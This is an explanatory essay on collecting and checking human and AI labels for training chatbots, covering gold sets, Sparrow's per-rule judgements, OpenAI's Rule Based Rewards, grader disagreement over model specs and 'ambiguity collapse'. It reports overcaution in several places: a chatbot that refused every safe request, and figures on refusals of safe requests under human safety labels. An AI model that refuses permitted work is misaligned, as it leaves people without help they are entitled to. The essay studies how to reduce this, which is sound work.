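A random set of gold items gives a fair estimate of overall fidelity but hardly tests rare rules. If one answer in 200 claims an invented experience, 200 random items will include about one such answer. Mu and colleagues avoided this problem in their gold set for OpenAI's safety rules by using a language model to generate conversations that covered every category of request and a wide range of faults. They then labelled the answers themselves. A set like this can show which rules raters misapply but not how often those rules come up, so a developer also needs a random set.

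Gold items can also improve the labels a developer already has, by showing which raters are more accurate. Say one rater matches the authors on 90% of gold items and two others match them on 60%. If their errors are independent, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, so the developer would do better to follow the first rater alone. The best general rule gives each rater's vote a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is that rater's accuracy. The first rater's vote then has a weight of about 2.2, and the other two have weights of about 0.4 each.

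The main drawback of gold items is how much of the authors' time they take. At ten minutes each, including discussion, 500 items would take every author about 83 hours. The discussion is worth the time, since OpenAI's researchers often disagreed about the hardest summaries until they had talked them over. Raters may also learn to recognise gold items and take more care with them, so the authors have to keep writing new ones.

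### One question per rule

When raters record only an overall preference, the developer has to guess which rule they applied. For its chatbot Sparrow, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, broke the behaviour it wanted into detailed rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", and asked raters whether an answer violated a particular one (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). It used these judgements to train a second reward model, which estimated whether the chatbot had broken a given rule in a conversation.

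Sparrow broke its rules in 8% of conversations in which people tried to make it break them. The researchers also collected overall preferences and let Sparrow look up evidence for its answers, so this figure doesn't show how much asking raters about each rule separately contributed.

Separate scores for each criterion are especially useful when a developer changes its priorities, as OpenAI did between InstructGPT's training labels and its final evaluations. If raters have scored truthfulness and helpfulness separately, the developer can give truthfulness more weight without asking anyone to judge the answers again.

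The method costs more per answer, and raters' small errors add up. If a rater wrongly reports a violation 5% of the time on each of 20 rules, and the mistakes are independent, 64% of faultless answers will be marked with at least one violation. Asking about only the three most relevant rules would cut that to 14%. Separate questions also cover only the rules someone has written, so this method would have missed the US hotline number until somebody thought to ask about it.

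### Repeated and reworded items

Gold items measure how often a rater departs from the policy but not whether the rater misread it or slipped. Repeated items can help to separate the two. Say a rater has a settled view on each pair of answers but departs from it at random a share e of the time. Two verdicts on the same pair will then match with probability:

(1 − e)² + e²

A rater who gives the same verdict on 82% of repeats therefore slips about 10% of the time. If the rater's settled view matches the policy on a share s of pairs, then:

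fidelity = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e

If this rater matches the gold labels on 74% of gold items, s is 80%. More breaks or a second rater could raise fidelity from 74% to about 80%, but only a better understanding of the policy could raise it further. The calculation assumes that slips are equally common on every pair, but they are probably more common on close ones.

A developer can reword items to test the question rather than the rater, and keep whichever wording brings raters closer to the policy writers' verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest dropping or giving less weight to ratings where nobody could have a real preference, such as those of greetings, and rewriting the question where raters misunderstood it.

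Repeating 5% of the items adds 5% to the cost of labelling. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full testing would be expensive and argue that even a small set of repeats would help, but they don't know how small it could be. They also leave open whether filtering labels this way produces a better reward model.

### Experts and hard cases

Some raters get an answer wrong because they don't know the subject. Coyne recommends experts for questions of fact, such as whether a dose is safe, but he bases this on the nature of the question and doesn't test it. The study of surgical images gives some support, since professional annotators made far fewer severe errors than Mechanical Turk workers. However, the professionals weren't surgeons, and outlining an instrument is a practised skill, so their advantage may have come from annotation practice rather than knowledge of surgery.

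Experts can still disagree about what an unclear rule means. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from Thailand's bar exam. All 29 agreed well (alpha = 0.75) where the marking rules prescribed how to grade. Where the rules were silent on a point of interpretation, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings.

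Someone with authority over the rules has to settle a case like that, so raters need a way to pass hard cases to the policy's authors. The InstructGPT team did this in a chat room with about 40 contractors. In a larger project, the authors would soon be overwhelmed. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref. At that rate, a project that labels 10,000 pairs a week would send the authors 3,900 pairs a week if it passed on every disagreement.

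The developer can review a sample of the disputes, group those with the same cause and rule on each group. One ruling on length, for example, could settle hundreds of disputes. If the developer adds the ruling to the instructions and turns a disputed case into a gold item, it can check whether raters have understood the ruling. But raters will only escalate cases they find hard or disagree about, so the developer won't see cases that they all confidently get wrong.

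### When the rule changes

After a rule change, an AI grader can help find the old labels that need replacing. Suppose a developer adds a rule against flattery, and 5,000 of the 100,000 pairs in its dataset differ in how much they flatter the user. If the grader picks out 8,000 pairs, including 4,500 of those 5,000, raters have to judge only 8,000 pairs again. The 500 that the grader missed keep their old labels, so the developer should check a sample of the pairs it didn't pick to estimate the number of misses.

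An AI grader could also replace the labels for that rule. When the rule changes, the developer rewrites the grader's question and reruns the grader on everything. OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards (Mu et al., 2024) applies this approach directly in training.

### How Rule Based Rewards work

The researchers first split their safety policy into *propositions*, which are true-or-false statements about an answer, such as "it contains a short apology", "it refuses the request" or "it criticises the user's morals". They then wrote rules for which combinations were good. The ideal reply to a request for advice on committing a crime apologises briefly and refuses, without judging the user. A reply that refuses but lectures is worse, and one that gives the advice is unacceptable.

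Next, the researchers marked which propositions were true of 518 gold completions (model answers to prompts). An AI grader answered the same questions, and the researchers revised its prompts by hand until its answers matched theirs more closely. Larger graders were much more accurate. The smallest was right 44% of the time, worse than a coin toss, and the next two sizes reached 68% and 75%. The largest, comparable in size to GPT-4, reached 94%, though that figure may be slightly high because the researchers had tuned the prompts on the same gold set.

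For each new answer, the grader gives the probability that each proposition is true. The researchers also combined these probabilities into broader classes, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". This produced between 18 and 23 numbers for an answer, depending on whether the policy called for compliance, a brief refusal or a sympathetic one. Each number, φ, has a weight, w, and the weighted sum goes on top of the ordinary reward model's score, r:

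total reward = r + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

The risotto answers show how this could work, although OpenAI used the method for safety rules. Suppose a reward model has learned that people enjoy the chef, and scores answer B at 1.2 and the plainer answer A at 0.7. The grader assigns a probability of 0.95 that B claims personal experience and 0.03 that A does. Multiplying these probabilities by a weight of −2 and adding the results to the original scores gives B a total of −0.70 and A a total of 0.64, so A now ranks higher.

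To choose the weights, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt: typically one ideal, two flawed and one with forbidden content. Their rules already determined how these should rank. A program then adjusted the weights to reduce a penalty for each pair of answers:

penalty = max(0, 1 − lead of the better answer)

In the risotto example, A leads by 1.34, so the penalty is zero. With a weight of −1, A would lead by 0.42 and the penalty would be 0.58. A laptop can fit the weights in a couple of minutes because there are so few of them.

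The total reward then steers the chatbot's training. The grader scores each refusal as the chatbot produces it, which avoids the imbalance in the labels that made OpenAI's first chatbot refuse every safe request. The method still depends on sorting requests correctly. Human labellers agreed with OpenAI's software on 85% of the requests it classed as ones to comply with, 90% of those it classed as needing a brief refusal, and 96% of those it classed as needing a sympathetic one.

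### What the comparison doesn't settle

Researchers who knew the policy well compared answers from three chatbots without knowing which chatbot had produced each one. All three had learned from human labels for helpfulness. One had no separate safety training, one also learned from human safety labels, and one had the rules.

| Safety training | Answers without forbidden content | Safe requests not refused | Combined score |
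|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The combined score, F1, is 2ab / (a + b), where a and b are the two percentages. It weights safety and usefulness about equally. A developer that would accept many needless refusals to avoid one dangerous answer might prefer the chatbot trained on human labels.

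The lead of 1.3 points over the chatbot without safety training is too small to be convincing. The two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so if they were independent, the difference would be only about 1.2 times its own standard error. The test may also have scored that chatbot too favorably. On 790 unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, only 69% of its answers were safe according to the grader's propositions, compared with 96% for the chatbot with the rules and nearly 100% for the one with human labels.

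The 5.4-point gap between the rules and the human labels is much larger, but it reflects only one set of labels, which the researchers had already had to fix by hand. Better instructions might have closed much of the gap. The researchers also cut the human data down to 518 completions to match the gold set, and the resulting chatbot did slightly worse on both safety and usefulness than the one with the rules. They call this a rough comparison because different people had labelled the two sets.

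The test covered requests that called for compliance or a brief refusal, but none that called for a sympathetic refusal, such as the self-harm requests behind the hotline problem. With the default settings, the rules did poorly on the style of sympathetic refusals. The researchers improved the style by including more requests of this kind in training.

### When graders apply the same text differently

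OpenAI designed its propositions to be narrow. Developers also use AI graders to apply whole policies, and the graders disagree much more on that task. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models from different companies OpenAI's full Model Spec. The models used it to judge 5,000 answers by OpenAI's chatbots to requests that set two values against each other.

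Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of the answers as breaking the Spec or doubtful, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5%, and OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5%. Each pair of graders agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers. When three graders give yes-or-no verdicts, either all three pairs agree or only one does, so these rates imply that the graders were unanimous on only about 58% of the answers. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two graders, was 0.42.

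Zhang and colleagues read the disputes and concluded that most came from different interpretations rather than oversights. In one, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the chatbot supplied it. o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, but Claude flagged it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. Claude was not always the stricter model. In another dispute, the chatbot explained how a bank might assess a loan, and Claude passed the answer while o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice.

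Graders would probably agree more often on ordinary conversations than on the hard cases the researchers had chosen. But in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) found a lot of disagreement on ordinary conversations too. They adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's published principles for Claude and had five smaller models apply them to 1,000 real conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations.

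Detailed definitions helped people labelling Twitter posts, and they also help models. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) reports that giving a panel of models a detailed document for each category cut disagreement between them by a factor of up to 57. It also finds that the models followed the documents more faithfully than human annotators, who tended to fall back on intuition and to pick only one category when several applied. It recommends that people write the rules and settle the remaining disputes instead of labelling conversations.

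*SpecEval* (2025) made a similar but smaller comparison. Three people judged whether each of 60 answers complied with a statement from the Model Spec, and AI graders agreed with each person at least as well, on average, as the other people did. But nobody compared either group's judgments with those of the people who wrote the Spec. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) notes that the Model Spec has no "ground truth", meaning no official set of correct verdicts.

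That paper proposes a way to detect grading errors without knowing the correct verdicts. A grader judges an answer against each rule separately, then against all the rules together. If it finds no violation of any single rule but finds that the answer violates the whole set, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong. The check assumes that breaking one rule breaks the whole set, which suits a list of prohibitions better than a policy that may require sacrificing warmth for accuracy.

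### Why a grader repeats an ambiguity

When a rule has two plausible meanings, a large group of people will usually divide between them, and the developer can see from the split in their labels that the rule is ambiguous. Copies of one AI grader share the same training and prompt, so they tend to choose the same meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) calls this loss of alternatives "ambiguity collapse". In one of its examples, an American judge asked a language model for the ordinary meaning of a legal term. The paper notes that a judge would normally compare several definitions and justify the choice.

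The effect on training can be large. If 60% of people read a rule one way, the Bradley–Terry formula scores the favoured answer 0.41 higher. If a grader applies that reading 97% of the time, the gap is about 3.5. The larger gap is an improvement if the developer meant the common reading, but otherwise it makes a mild error strong, even though the grader's labels look cleaner than the people's.

Asking the same grader again does little to expose ambiguities. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that individual graders are reasonably consistent with themselves but disagree substantially with each other. A panel of different models will therefore expose some ambiguities, but not those that all the models resolve in the same way. In the Thai bar exam study, 22 of the 26 models graded the disputed answers in or near the range of the two examiners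 who agreed, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading. Larger and more expensive models followed the same pattern. A developer that chose its grader for agreeing with most of the examiners would have adopted the majority's reading without making a deliberate choice to do so.

Rewriting a rule can remove ambiguity, but it may change what the rule requires. He et al. had a model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement among 12 ways of reading them, such as narrowly or broadly. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for yes-or-no verdicts is 0 when all the readings agree and 1 when they split evenly. One rule originally required answers to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revision only barred answers from promoting or condoning them, and average entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03.

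The first version is confusing because most conversations have nothing to do with torture. A risotto recipe, for example, breaks the rule on a strict reading because it doesn't discourage cruelty. The revision fixes this, but unlike the original, it would also allow a neutral answer to someone who praises slavery. Most of the seven people who checked the selected revisions saw no substantial change in meaning. He et al. acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule does what its author intended, and only the author can confirm that it does.

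### Dividing the work between people and graders

A developer can divide the labeling between people and AI graders. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested one way of doing this for judging whether statements were factual. An AI rater handled the cases it was confident about, and people handled the rest with help from AI. The combination did better than either the people or the AI rater alone. Giving people AI help on every case improved their ratings, but not enough to beat the AI rater by itself.

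Some invented figures show where the gain comes from:

| Cases | Share of all cases | AI grader is right | People with AI help are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader is confident | 80% | 95% | 90% |
| Grader is unsure | 20% | 60% | 75% |

The grader alone would be right 88% of the time, and people alone 87%. If people judged only the fifth of cases where the grader's confidence is low, overall accuracy would rise to 91%. All of this gain depends on the grader being less accurate when its confidence is low. If it were right 88% of the time regardless of its confidence, sending people a fifth of the cases would leave accuracy at just under 88%.

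The best cutoff for sending cases to a person will also shift as graders improve, so the developer has to keep testing it. A grader may apply the wrong meaning of a rule with high confidence, and those cases will not reach a person. The policy's authors should therefore also judge a random sample of the cases graded with high confidence.

Another way to divide the work is by type of question. Mu and colleagues suggest using rules for specific requirements, such as avoiding slang in an essay, and human preferences for qualities that are harder to define, such as the essay's coherence. They tested such a combination by adding their rules to a reward model trained on human safety labels. In a medium-sized chatbot, refusals of safe requests fell from about 25% to 8%, but the share of answers without forbidden content also fell, from 99% to 96%.

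They did the same with a reward model trained on outdated safety labels. The rules made that chatbot safer and reduced its refusals of safe requests by 10%, which suggests a developer can correct for some old labels without replacing them.

### When disagreement is worth keeping

All of these remedies pull labels towards the policy writers' views. That is the goal when raters are standing in for the writers, but it does harm when raters are supposed to contribute their own views. Suppose 10% of the public finds a type of joke demeaning, and such jokes make up 40% of a screening test whose designers have labelled them harmless. Raters from that group can match the designers on at most 60% of the test. If the cutoff is 75%, none of them is hired, and the finished labels contain no objections to the jokes.

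Tighter instructions can have the same result by telling those raters to ignore their objection, and so can AI graders that never produce the minority's reading. Coyne warns that developers who want to learn what the public thinks may still use methods that treat its disagreements as noise.

He proposes giving each dimension of a judgement its own pipeline, with its own raters, instructions, checks and way of pooling labels. For example, if an answer explains a painkiller dose with a joke, the developer can strictly screen the raters who judge its tone and still keep what pharmacists know about the dose and what the public thinks of the joke.

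Coyne would also divide broad qualities such as helpfulness, which covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length. He cites 2024 work by Ivison and colleagues in which labels for separate aspects worked better than overall labels. He accepts that separate pipelines need more computing power and that at some point another one would not be worth adding.

The developer still has to weigh the sets of labels against each other, but Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, even if unstated. Separate pipelines make the weighting explicit, but the developer can still choose it badly. If the rewards are simply added together and tone has enough weight, a charming answer that gives the wrong dose will outscore a dull but correct one. For some dimensions, the developer may do better to treat the experts' verdict as a requirement for every answer.
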